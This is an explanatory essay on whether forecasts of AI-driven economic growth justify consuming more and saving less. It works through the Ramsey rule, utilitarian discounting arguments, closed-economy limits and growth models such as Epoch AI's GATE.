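# Does expected AI-driven growth justify consuming more now and saving less?

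## What is the argument for saving less when the future will be richer?

Saving moves consumption from the present to the future. A richer future weakens the case for saving, because extra consumption does less good for someone who already has plenty. Some people who build artificial intelligence expect it to raise economic growth far above anything rich countries have experienced. If they are right, money saved today will go to people (perhaps the savers themselves) who need it much less, which is a reason to consume more now. Economists weigh this reason using a formula called the Ramsey rule.

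Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year and expects to spend ten times as much in twenty years, at today's prices, whether or not it saves more. If it saves another $1,000 at a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, it will have about $2,650 by then. That is only about half a percent of its future annual spending, while $1,000 is 2 percent of its current spending. If equal percentage changes in consumption matter equally, the household loses nearly four times as much well-being as it gains by saving the money. The same reasoning applies to a whole society, except that the people who consume less may die before the benefits arrive.

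### The quantities in the rule

Consumption is what people use for their own benefit in a year, such as food, housing, medical care and holidays. Saving is the income they do not consume. It earns a real return, r, which is the percentage it grows each year after inflation.

Two further numbers describe how the saver values consumption at different dates. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the saver discounts wellbeing merely because it comes later. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage by which the value of one more unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by one percent. Economists usually build η into a utility function, which converts consumption c into wellbeing u:

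u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Saving decisions depend on the slope of this function, u′(c) = c^(−η). This slope is called marginal utility, and it measures the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption would add. A tenfold rise in consumption cuts marginal utility to 1/10 of its original level if η = 1, about 1/32 if η = 1.5, and 1/100 if η = 2. If η were zero, an extra dollar would add as much wellbeing for a billionaire as for a poor person, and the argument for saving less would fail.

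The formula divides by zero when η = 1, but the slope of utility is still 1/c. The natural logarithm has that slope, so this case is called "log utility". With log utility, a given percentage change in consumption changes utility by the same amount at every level of consumption.

### Moving one unit from this year to next

Suppose a saver consumes c₀ this year, expects to consume c₁ next year, and considers shifting a single unit from the one to the other. Giving up the unit costs u′(c₀) of wellbeing now. By next year the unit has become 1 + r units, each worth u′(c₁) when it arrives. The saver divides that by 1 + ρ because it comes a year late. The shift leaves total wellbeing unchanged when cost and gain are equal:

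u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ)

Now put c^(−η) in place of u′(c), write g for the growth of consumption between the two years, and rearrange:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η

When the rates are small, this is very nearly

r = ρ + ηg

which is the Ramsey rule. It holds exactly if interest and growth compound continuously instead of once a year.

The AI argument rests on ηg, the only term that reflects a richer future. This term would be zero if consumption didn't grow, however impatient the saver, because impatience enters only through ρ. The argument therefore still needs an answer from someone who sets ρ to zero because they think it wrong to discount later wellbeing at all.

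With ρ at 1 percent, η at 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the rule gives 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 percent. With growth of 10 percent, it gives 1 + 1.5 × 10 = 16 percent. (The exact yearly formula gives 4.05 and 16.5.) Impatience contributes one percentage point in both cases, so all of the increase comes from the saver's expectation of being richer.

### Two ways to read it

Anyone with a growth forecast can use the rule to calculate the required return, ρ + ηg. This is the lowest return at which saving one more unit does at least as much good as consuming it now. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calls it the "welfare-preserving rate of return on savings".

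Greaves lists the values that several economists have used in the rule. In his 2007 review of climate policy, Nicholas Stern used ρ of 0.1 percent, η of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, which gives a required return of 1.4 percent. A year later, William Nordhaus used ρ of 1 percent, η of 2 and growth of 2 percent, which gives 5 percent. They disagreed mainly about ρ and η, since neither expected growth above 2 percent. With 10 percent growth, the required return would be about 10 percent on Stern's values and 21 percent on Nordhaus's, both well above the 5 percent that Nordhaus's original figures gave.

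The required return is only a test of whether to save a unit or consume it, not a way to rank investments. As Greaves points out, a project can pass this test even when another project would do better.

The rule can also run the other way. If the saver knows the return, it gives the rate at which consumption should grow:

g = (r − ρ) / η

At a return of 4 percent, with the same ρ and η as before, consumption should grow by 2 percent a year. At 5 percent, it should grow by about 2.7 percent. Each extra percentage point of return adds two thirds of a point to consumption growth. This response, 1/η, is called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

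A household whose saving fails the test should save less, or borrow if it can find a lender. Suppose it can earn 5 percent, but its consumption is on course to rise by 10 percent a year. Saving less or borrowing raises its consumption today and lowers it in later years, so consumption grows more slowly and the required return falls. The household should stop reducing its saving or borrowing more when its consumption is growing by about 2.7 percent a year, because the required return has then fallen to the 5 percent it can earn.

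### From Ramsey to models of AI

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked "how much of its income should a nation save?" He found that along the best path, marginal utility falls at the interest rate, or at the interest rate minus ρ if people discount the future at rate ρ. If marginal utility is c^(−η), this condition gives the modern rule.

Ramsey concluded that people save far too little. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year ought to save about £300 of it. But he assumed that the only new inventions would be those brought about by the accumulation of wealth itself, and he knew that this assumption mattered a great deal. He wrote that inventions affect saving "in two opposite ways". They create new needs, which people can meet better if they have saved beforehand, and they raise productive capacity, which makes saving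 beforehand less urgent. The argument for saving less because of expected AI-driven growth rests on the second effect.

Ramsey's paper was then forgotten for about thirty-five years, according to Gaspard's *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (2009). Economists in the Depression were concerned with idle factories, so a theory that assumed full employment was of little use to them. In 1965, David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans made Ramsey's saving problem the core of a general model of economic growth. Modellers of AI still use this Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans framework. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how automation could change the economy, an imaginary planner uses it to choose how much to save and how much to invest in AI.

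### How much growth do people expect?

The highest growth figures come from people in or close to the AI industry. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, thought 30 percent or more possible in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, which the economists Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

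Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely within the next ten to fifteen years. They expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but doubt that these will turn into output so fast, since automation would have to spread through the whole economy and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines now make. They offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, without calling it a forecast, and have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich in that time grows by 16.6 percent. The household that expects a tenfold rise in twenty years is counting on about 12 percent a year, which is within Amodei's range.

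Surveys give lower growth forecasts than Amodei's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, compared forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in each group expects the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, against 2 percent or less in typical official and private forecasts. The study also covered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and even if it happens, their median forecast for 2050 is growth of only 3.5 percent. The AI experts' figure is 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. So the disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how very capable AI would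 affect the economy, and less about whether it is coming.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three scenarios up to 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. In the "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about a tenth of the nearly 11,000 Americans surveyed held views that match this scenario.

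The gap is much narrower for the coming year. Elon Musk, who endorsed Douglas's remark about doublings, thinks AI could lift US growth to 4 percent in 2027, while the Federal Reserve's median projection is 2.4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026).

With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, these are the returns that saving would have to earn:

| Yearly growth | Who expects or models it | Required return |
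|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median respondent, Forecasting Research Institute | 4.75% |
| 3.5% | Economists, for 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 6.25% |
| 4–5% | Baseline of Moll and Imas | 7–8.5% |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 16–23.5% |
| 15% | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 23.5% |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 46% |

These forecasts are for GDP, but the g in the rule is the growth of consumption per person or, for a household, of its own consumption. GDP and consumption can grow at very different rates. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and Anthropic describes total labour income as barely changed. A worker who owns no shares would see little of the 15 percent, and so would have little reason to save less on these grounds.

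The table also treats each forecast as certain. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who applied the Ramsey rule to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that under uncertainty each possible future counts in proportion to the marginal utility of consumption in it. Suppose the household gives even odds to a tenfold rise in its consumption over twenty years and to ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. Its required return would be 20 percent a year if it were sure of the tenfold rise and 4 percent if it were sure of ordinary growth. At even odds it is only about 7.4 percent, because an extra dollar is worth much more to the household if growth stays ordinary. Explosive growth that is likely but not certain therefore raises the required return by far less than the headline forecasts suggest.

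### Why the rule does not settle the matter

A higher required return is a reason to save less only if the return savers can get rises by less. At 2 percent growth and a 4 percent return, the saver with ρ of 1 percent and η of 1.5 has no reason to save more or less. The same is true at 10 percent growth and a 16 percent return, so if AI makes capital productive enough to pay 16 percent, faster growth is no reason to save less.

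The Ramsey rule also leaves open the level at which consumption should start, since it determines only how fast consumption should grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives an example of an economy in which infinitely many paths satisfy the rule. At a return of 5 percent, a household that consumes $40,000 this year and one that consumes $60,000 both follow the rule if each then raises its consumption by 2.7 percent a year. The right starting level depends on what the household can afford over its lifetime, which AI could also change by affecting its future income and the return on its savings. The Ramsey rule alone therefore does not determine whether someone who expects AI-driven growth should save less.

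## Why would a utilitarian leave less to richer people?

A utilitarian judges a choice by the total wellbeing it produces and gives everyone's wellbeing the same weight. That sounds like a reason to save generously, since people not yet born count as much as people alive today. But if later people will be much richer, the same view can favour saving less. The argument has four premises:

1. A given amount of wellbeing counts equally, whoever has it and whenever it occurs.
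2. An extra unit of consumption adds less wellbeing for someone who already consumes more.
3. Later people will consume more than people do now.
4. Saving takes consumption from people now and gives it to later people.

If all four are true, saving moves resources from poorer people to richer ones, so it is worthwhile only if the return is high enough to make up for the smaller benefit richer people get from each extra unit.

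Economists made this argument long before it was applied to AI. In 1964 Gordon Tullock defended discounting against the charge that it is unfair to future generations by arguing that they will be wealthier than the present one. William Baumol argued similarly in *On the Social Rate of Discount* (1968), a paper on how governments should discount the future benefits of public investment. He likened investing more for the future to Robin Hood in reverse, because it takes from the poor and gives to people with several times their income.

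The legal scholar Lawrence Zelenak imagined Robin Hood comparing the people of 2016 with those of 2091, whose living standards might be more than four times as high, and taking from the richer later people to help the poorer earlier ones, according to Dorf on Law's *Robin Hood Travels Through Time* (2016). A fourfold rise over 75 years requires growth of only 1.9 percent a year. If AI makes people ten times richer in twenty years, the case for such a transfer is much stronger.

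In *The Economics of Resources or the Resources of Economics* (1974), Robert Solow suggested that our ancestors were so much poorer than we are that perhaps they should have saved less and consumed more. But he added that they surely never expected incomes to rise so far. He took this as a warning against leaving the future to people's mistaken expectations. The warning applies equally to anyone who saves less today because of a forecast about AI.

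### How high the return would have to be

If consumption rises tenfold in twenty years, marginal utility falls to 1/10^η of its present level, so a saved unit has to grow by a factor of 10^η to break even. The table gives the results for several values of η, first with no pure time preference and then with ρ at 1 percent.

| η | Worth of a unit in twenty years, relative to one now | What $1,000 must become | Break-even return, ρ = 0 | Break-even return, ρ = 1% |
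|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3.2 | $3,200 | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 1/10 | $10,000 | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 1.5 | 1/32 | $32,000 | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 1/100 | $100,000 | 25.9% | 27.2% |

The dollar amounts assume ρ = 0. In every row, a 5 percent return is too low for saving to break even. It would be enough only if η were about 0.42 or lower.

Moving from η = 1 to η = 2 roughly doubles the break-even return, whereas impatience adds little.

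### Rejecting impatience and keeping the argument

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination". Solow found this view convincing for a society's decisions, though not as a description of how individuals behave. He added that a society with no pure time preference would still discount future consumption if it knew that the future would be richer. These positions are consistent because pure time preference means discounting wellbeing itself, while the argument from wealth is that an extra unit of consumption produces less wellbeing for richer people.

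The difference is clearest when the future will be poorer. Suppose consumption will fall by 1 percent a year and η is 1. With ρ at zero, the required return is about −1 percent, so people should save even at a loss of up to about 1 percent a year, because their successors will need the money more. With ρ at 3 percent, the required return is about 2 percent, so people should refuse investments that return less than that, even those that would help their poorer successors.

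Solow described a more extreme case, in an economy that depends on exhaustible resources such as oil. Even if technology would allow living standards to rise forever, a planner with a positive ρ may choose a path on which consumption per person falls towards zero. The planner would choose rising living standards if ρ were zero. Solow remarked that nobody has asked the last generation whether it agrees that its satisfactions matter less.

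A fixed discount rate hides this difference. In 1972 the US Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to discount costs and benefits at 10 percent a year. At that rate, a benefit a century away counts for less than one ten-thousandth of the same benefit today, as Robinson notes in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*. With η = 1, wealth alone would justify this only if we expected people to be more than ten thousand times richer by then.

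Discounting wellbeing by date also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) objects that it counts against the young, because they have more of their lives ahead of them. With ρ at 1 percent, a good year at age 70 for someone who is now 20 counts 61 percent as much as a good year now for someone who is 70.

The usual defence of a positive ρ is that people are impatient. *The Social Discount Rate* (2000), by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, describes how economists routinely give the government in their models the same discount rate as private citizens. It also cites Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz's objection that a government with a lower rate overrides its citizens' preferences. A utilitarian can answer that those preferences leave out the people who will live with the results but cannot yet vote.

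Ramsey may have held both views. In a talk to a private Cambridge society, before he wrote his paper on saving, he seemed content to discount the distant future. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ramsey report the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper was about the public one. A household might likewise discount its own later pleasures and still think its government should not.

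The two kinds of discounting can be hard to tell apart when we observe only how people save. Ramsey showed that, at a constant interest rate, someone who discounts the future saves exactly like someone who doesn't discount it but has marginal utility that falls faster. At a return of 5 percent, a saver with ρ of 1 percent and η of 1.5 behaves like one with ρ of zero and η of about 1.9. Both want their consumption to grow by a little over 2.5 percent a year. But if both come to expect their consumption to rise tenfold in twenty years, the impatient saver needs a return of about 20 percent and the patient one about 24 percent.

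### Ramsey's bliss

If society lasts forever and all later wellbeing counts in full, the total may be infinite however much people save, so comparing totals does not show which plan is best. Ramsey solved this by assuming that economic means can provide only up to some maximum rate of enjoyment, which he called "bliss". He then added up how far each year falls short of bliss. That sum can be finite, and the best plan is the one that makes it smallest.

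Under the resulting rule, the amount saved each year, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the gap between bliss and current enjoyment. Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a simple explanation. Suppose a family ought to save £300 this year and saves £299 instead. It gains the pleasure that £1 buys, but it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late, so it loses 1/300 of a year's worth of the gap between bliss and its current enjoyment. At the best rate of saving, the gain and the loss are equal.

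Under this rule, the family in Ramsey's example should save £300 of its £500 income. He scored bliss, reached at £5,000 a year, at 8 and spending of £200 a year at 3, a gap of 5. At £200 a year, spending an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a point, and £300 × 1/60 is also 5.

In Ramsey's scores, extra money does much less good for richer families. A family gains one point by going from £150 to £200 and one point by going from £2,000 to £5,000, so a pound does about sixty times as much good in the lower range. An η of 1.4 would give roughly the same decline. Ramsey still recommended heavy saving, because the family in his example becomes rich only by saving. The argument from AI concerns people who will be rich even if nobody saves more for them.

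### What η says about inequality

The argument's second premise can be a claim about psychology or about morality. For a strict utilitarian, η measures how quickly people benefit less from extra consumption as they get richer. Others think a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, even if it adds no more wellbeing, and they can use a higher η to express that priority. The Ramsey rule uses one number for both, so economists who agree about how much people benefit from extra consumption can still disagree about η.

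One way to choose a value is to imagine taking a dollar from someone who consumes ten times as much as someone else, and to ask how much of it could go to waste on the way before the transfer did more harm than good. With η = 0.5, at least 32 cents must reach the poorer person. With η = 1 it is 10 cents, and with η = 2 it is a single cent. (How economists try to measure η is a separate question.)

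As η becomes extremely large, any gain to the poorer person outweighs any loss to the richer one. Solow sometimes used a standard like this, without committing himself to it. He looked for the highest consumption per person that society could keep constant forever. If AI will make later people richer anyway, this standard favours consuming more now, until consumption per person is equal across generations.

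Someone who uses a high η to justify leaving less to rich descendants has to apply the same η to people who are poor today. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year and someone else lives on $5,000 at the same prices. With η = 1, giving the poorer person $1,000 does about nine times as much good as spending it on the household. If the household will be ten times richer in twenty years, saving the $1,000 at 5 percent until then does only about a quarter as much good as spending it on the household now. So the utilitarian argument favours saving less, but it favours giving the difference to someone much poorer over spending it on oneself.

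Few people who save less because they expect to be rich will give the money away. They could reply that they owe more to themselves and their children than to strangers. Many moral views allow that, but the reply is inconsistent with the first premise. A family that puts its own members first may also want to leave them money no matter how rich they become.

A government that uses a high η has a better reason to stop well short of equal incomes. High taxes discourage work and investment, so large transfers shrink the total there is to share. The government would still have to support much more redistribution than most governments attempt.

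Choosing a low η avoids these demands, but when growth is ordinary and ρ is close to zero, it can require enormous sacrifices for the future. Partha Dasgupta calculated that Stern's values could imply saving 97.5 percent of output. In a lecture on discounting, Kenneth Arrow proposed that each generation could recognise a duty to treat all generations equally without feeling bound to sacrifice itself completely. Rapid growth from AI would ease this conflict, since equal treatment would require much less saving. In the tenfold case, even an η as low as 0.5 would not justify saving at a 5 percent return, because it requires a return of 5.9 percent.

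Maya Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, finds a different test of consistency in how people treat the old and the young today. One possible implication of a discount rate, in her example, is that a government should take $1 from a 70-year-old in order to give 10 cents to a 20-year-old. Here is how a very low rate could lead to that:

- Suppose 20-year-olds would give up $1 now for $10 at age 70, a return of about 4.7 percent a year.
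- Suppose the government does not discount at all, so that it values a dollar for a 70-year-old in fifty years as highly as a dollar for a 70-year-old today.
- Then $1 for a 20-year-old today is worth as much to the government as $10 for a 70-year-old today.

A government that finds this transfer absurd has a reason to discount at a rate closer to the one its citizens use for themselves. This weakens the case for a very low discount rate at ordinary rates of growth. It is less of a problem for the argument from AI, because citizens who expected to be ten times richer in twenty years would themselves want a return much higher than 4.7 percent to delay consumption.

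### Poor people in a rich future

"Ten times richer" is an average, and Ramsey explicitly left aside how consumption is divided among people. Suppose that in twenty years a tenth of the population still consumes what everyone does today, while the other nine tenths consume eleven times as much. The average is still ten times today's level. But if everyone receives an equal share of the proceeds of saving, a unit is now worth much more than the table suggests:

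| η | Break-even return if everyone is ten times richer | If a tenth of people are no richer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 11.8% |

These figures again assume that ρ is zero. The effect is larger with η = 2 because a higher η gives more weight to the people left behind. If the proceeds went only to them, a unit would be worth as much in twenty years as it is now, and saving would break even at a return of zero.

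The objection therefore depends on who receives the savings. Ordinary saving goes mostly to the savers and their heirs, who are unlikely to be the poorest people of the future. A fund set aside for the poor would be an exception. But if a rich future society were generous, it could help its poor with very little loss to its own wellbeing, and people today would have less reason to save for them.

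Tyler Cowen argues in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007) that discounting future welfare is the wrong way to allow for wealth. If extra money does less good for the rich, an analyst can give it less weight when it goes to rich people and more when it goes to poor people, whenever they live. Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit had already argued in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that the reason to give less weight to a benefit for richer successors is their wealth, not the date. This view allows people to leave less to rich descendants, but not to use those descendants' wealth to justify neglecting someone who will be poor in the same year.

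### Things that money cannot replace

Some saving protects things that later people could not buy back. Baumol made an exception for such cases despite his remark about Robin Hood, because no amount of future wealth could restore the Grand Canyon if a hydroelectric scheme destroyed it. Getting richer also doesn't make every harm less serious, since a painful illness may be just as bad for a billionaire as for a poor person.

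Suppose people who are ten times richer would pay ten times as much to keep a forest. With η = 1, each of those dollars does a tenth as much good as a dollar today, so the forest is worth as much in wellbeing as it is now. With η = 0.5 it is worth about three times as much, and with η = 2 only a tenth as much. A high η can therefore weaken the case for protecting even something irreplaceable, unless people's willingness to pay for it rises faster than their incomes.

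The loss may also threaten the growth that is supposed to make people rich. In Solow's simplest model, with no technical progress and a constant population, society can maintain a constant standard of living for ever if machines and labour can replace a resource that runs out easily enough, and if capital contributes more to output than the resource does. If machines and labour are poor substitutes for the resource, society cannot maintain any standard of living above zero for ever. In that case, future people would not be richer, and the argument's third premise would be false.

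These exceptions cover only some of what people save for. A pension fund mostly pays for ordinary consumption, so a government could spend more on protecting forests and still encourage people to put less into their pensions.

Cowen further argues in *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* that discounting by marginal utility works only for very small changes in a person's wealth, and many decisions that affect later generations are not small. If η = 1 and future people will be ten times richer than we are, a little extra consumption is worth a tenth as much to them as to us. But if they would have been only twice as rich without our savings, the savings raise their consumption from twice ours to ten times ours. Each extra unit is then worth, on average, about a fifth of what a unit is worth to us today, which is twice what the calculation for a small change gives.

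## Does it matter whether the growth depends on our saving?

Most of the examples so far assume the future will be richer however much people save today. That is reasonable for a single saver, since a retired teacher who spends her savings on a cruise will not delay AI. But AI runs on chips, power stations and data centres, and somebody has to give up consumption to pay for them. Expected growth is a reason to consume more now if it will arrive anyway, but it can be a reason to consume less if people must pay for it first.

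### Growth that arrives anyway

Imagine a life with two periods of twenty years each. A household earns y₁ in the first and y₂ in the second, and it can lend or borrow as much as it likes at a return of r per period. Its consumption, c₁ and c₂, has to fit its lifetime budget:

c₁ + c₂/(1 + r) = y₁ + y₂/(1 + r)

As in the Ramsey rule, the best plan makes consumption grow by a factor that depends on the return, on impatience (ρ, here also per period) and on η. Call this factor G:

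G = c₂/c₁ = ((1 + r)/(1 + ρ))^(1/η)

Replacing c₂ in the budget with G × c₁ gives

c₁ = ((1 + r) × y₁ + y₂) / (1 + r + G)

One more unit of later income therefore raises consumption now by 1/(1 + r + G). The elasticity η can change the size of this increase, but the increase is positive for every positive η.

With no interest and no impatience, G is 1 whatever η is, so the household wants to consume the same amount in both periods. If it earns 100 in each period, it consumes 100 in each. If it learns that it will instead earn 1,000 in the second period, it borrows 450 and consumes 550 now. It then repays the 450 and has 550 left to consume.

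Interest makes borrowing less attractive, but later income still raises consumption now. Suppose money doubles over twenty years, a return of about 3.5 percent a year. The household is still not impatient and earns 100 in the first period.

| η | Consumption now if later income is 100 | Consumption now if later income is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 75 | 300 |
| 2 | 88 | 351 |

At each η, the household switches from saving to borrowing, and its consumption quadruples because the present value of its lifetime income has risen from 150 to 600.

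This result assumes that the return stays the same and that the household can borrow. If AI also raised the return, the higher return could either raise or lower consumption now, depending on η. If no bank will lend against future income from AI, the household with η = 1 can raise its consumption only from 75 to 100, by saving nothing.

### Why everyone cannot do it at once

If every household expects to be ten times richer and wants to borrow, nobody wants to lend. A closed economy, which does not trade with or borrow from the rest of the world, cannot consume goods it has not yet produced.

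Suppose an economy can neither store nor invest its output, which is 100 per household today and will be 1,000 in twenty years. The interest rate has to rise until households are content to consume 100 now, neither borrowing nor lending. With η = 1 and no impatience, that rate is 12.2 percent a year, the break-even return for a tenfold rise over twenty years. The prospect of AI raises the interest rate but does not change what anyone consumes today.

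Real economies invest part of their output, so they can consume more by investing less. But they can't raise consumption nearly as much as a household that can borrow. Epoch AI's paper on GATE, the automation simulation mentioned earlier, puts world saving at about 27 percent of output. If the world stopped investing altogether, its consumption could rise by only 37 percent, compared with 450 percent for the household that borrowed 450. Machines and buildings would also wear out without being replaced.

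Investment would stop falling long before it reached zero. People would abandon the least profitable projects first, so the return on the least profitable remaining project would rise. Consuming more now and less later would also lower the return people require to save. Investment would settle where these two returns were equal.

If AI will enrich one country sooner than others, that country can also borrow from them and repay the loans out of its later income. This does not work if AI enriches the whole world at the same time.

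### Growth that saving pays for

Faster growth raises the return a project must earn to justify saving for it, but some projects may still earn enough. In the earlier example, the required return was 16 percent with 10 percent growth. That society should still build a data centre that earns 20 percent a year, but not one that earns 10 percent, which would have been worthwhile at 2 percent growth.

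AI may also create more projects with returns high enough to justify investing in them. Suppose a closed economy produces 100 now and will produce 100 later if it invests nothing, but each unit it invests now yields ten units later. With η = 1 and no impatience, people should invest 45 and consume 55 now, which lets them consume 550 later. The household that could borrow against its later income also consumed 550 later, but it consumed 550 now as well, ten times as much as people in this economy.

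They will be rich only if they save, so it would be a mistake for them to save less because they expect to be rich. If they invested just 20, they would consume 80 now and 300 later. An extra unit invested would then need to yield only 3.75 units to be worthwhile, and it would yield ten.

A single household can take AI-driven growth as given, because its $1,000 makes no noticeable difference to AI. Households as a group can't, because if they all saved less, AI companies would have to offer higher returns to raise money, which would make saving more attractive. For a single household, it matters whether it can earn those returns, not whether its own money contributes to the growth.

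### How much to save when technology improves by itself

In a simple Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans model without technical progress, consumption per person settles at a constant level. As HET Website's *Optimal Growth* notes, this does not fit the history of industrialised countries. The simplest remedy is to assume that each worker becomes more productive by a fixed percentage every year, however much people save, though even technology that costs nothing usually needs equipment. Mirrlees's *Optimum Growth when Technology is Changing* (1967) examines optimal saving in an economy whose technology improves.

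In the standard model with this kind of progress, the best long-run saving rate has a simple formula. Let α be capital's share of income and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and suppose the population is constant. Two conditions determine how much to save:

- The last unit of capital has to earn the required return after wear, so capital is worth α/(ρ + ηg + δ) years of output.
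- Capital has to grow as fast as output, and people also have to replace what wears out, so each year's investment is g + δ of the capital stock.

Multiplying the two gives the share of output to save, including the part that only replaces worn-out capital:

s = α(g + δ) / (ρ + ηg + δ)

Growth appears twice. In the denominator it raises the bar for investment, while in the numerator it increases the amount of equipment the economy needs. With GATE's values for α (0.35) and δ (6.5 percent), ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, the best saving rate is 28 percent at 2 percent growth, 26 percent at 10 percent growth and 24 percent at 30 percent growth. So even an enormous acceleration, once it is under way, lowers the saving rate by only about four percentage points. (With η = 1, the rate would rise slightly.)

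AI could also raise α by letting machines do more of the work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with growth of 15 percent, α would be 0.55 if capital received all the income that workers did not. The formula would then give a saving rate of 39 percent, well above the 28 percent for ordinary growth, even though people would be getting richer much faster.

These figures describe an economy that has been growing at the new rate for a long time. The case for consuming more is stronger earlier, when people already expect the growth but the technology has not yet made their capital more productive.

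### When the news comes before the growth

Economists have studied this earlier stage, without AI in mind, to learn whether news about future productivity could cause booms and recessions. Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier, among others, found that many versions of the standard growth model cannot produce a boom from good news. Jaimovich and Rebelo (2006), in *Can News About the Future Drive the Business Cycle?*, explain why. People who expect to be richer consume more and work less to have more leisure, so output falls and the good news causes a recession.

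Investment falls even if people do not work less. Jaimovich and Rebelo consider a version of their model in which feeling richer does not change working hours and firms run their machines at a fixed rate. Output then cannot change until productivity does. Consumption rises on the news, so in a closed economy investment has to fall by the same amount.

By contrast, the median forecast of long-run earnings growth for companies in the S&P 500 rose from about 11.5 to 17.7 percent a year between 1995 and 2001. Those companies tended to invest more when the forecasts were higher, but their earnings actually grew by about 11 percent a year from 1995 to 2000.

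To get a boom from good news, Jaimovich and Rebelo changed the standard model in three ways:

- Firms can run their machines harder, at the cost of wearing them out faster.
- Changing the level of investment quickly is expensive, so firms that will want more capital later start investing early.
- People who feel richer hardly reduce their working hours in the short run.

Investing early makes further investment cheaper, so a firm will install a machine even if it is worth slightly less than it cost. When machines are worth less, firms have less reason to limit wear on the ones they own, so they run them harder. Each hour of work then produces more, and people work longer. Output therefore rises before the new technology arrives. In the main simulation, people learn that productivity will rise permanently by 1 percent two quarters later, and consumption, investment and hours worked all rise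 immediately.

Beaudry and Portier had already found another way to get a boom in a 2004 model. People in the model want to use durable and non-durable goods together, so news that non-durable goods will become easier to produce leads them to build up durable ones in advance. But neither good takes physical capital to produce, so the model is less useful for thinking about data centres.

Good news about future productivity raises consumption in both the standard model and Jaimovich and Rebelo's version, as the argument from wealth predicts. In the standard model people consume more by investing less, whereas in Jaimovich and Rebelo's they produce more. Barsky, Basu and Lee (2014), in *Whither News Shocks?*, estimated the effects of such news using data such as share prices, consumer confidence and inflation. They found that consumption typically rises, but that investment, purchases of durable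 goods and hours worked do not rise with it. This is closer to the standard model, and it suggests that people can consume some of their expected future wealth early by investing less.

So far, investment in AI has risen rather than fallen. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. It adds that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The higher spending does not refute the standard model, because investment elsewhere could fall at the same time. But in the simplest news models, productivity rises on a known date whatever anyone does beforehand, whereas a company that expects to profit from AI has to pay for data centres first.

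### What GATE's planner chooses

GATE covers this case, because almost all of its growth comes from investment. The model holds the general level of technology fixed, whereas Mirrlees and others allowed it to improve. Apart from slight population growth, the model's economy can expand only if its planner invests in more capital, more computing power or better AI.

Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on chips and software. It also divides computing power between training AI systems and running them. More training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do now, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The planner maximizes total wellbeing from consumption, discounting future wellbeing at 5 percent a year. The planner cannot use more output in a year than the world produces that year, so the closed-economy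 limit applies.

In March 2025, Epoch AI reported that with the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to developing AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the best level of spending for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The world pays its workers roughly $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value, so the planner gains a great deal by getting there sooner.

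Most of this spending comes before AI produces much. The planner frees some of the money for data centres and chip plants by building fewer conventional factories and offices. But 24 percent of output is nearly everything the world now saves, so if consumption stayed at its present share, almost nothing would be left for ordinary investment.

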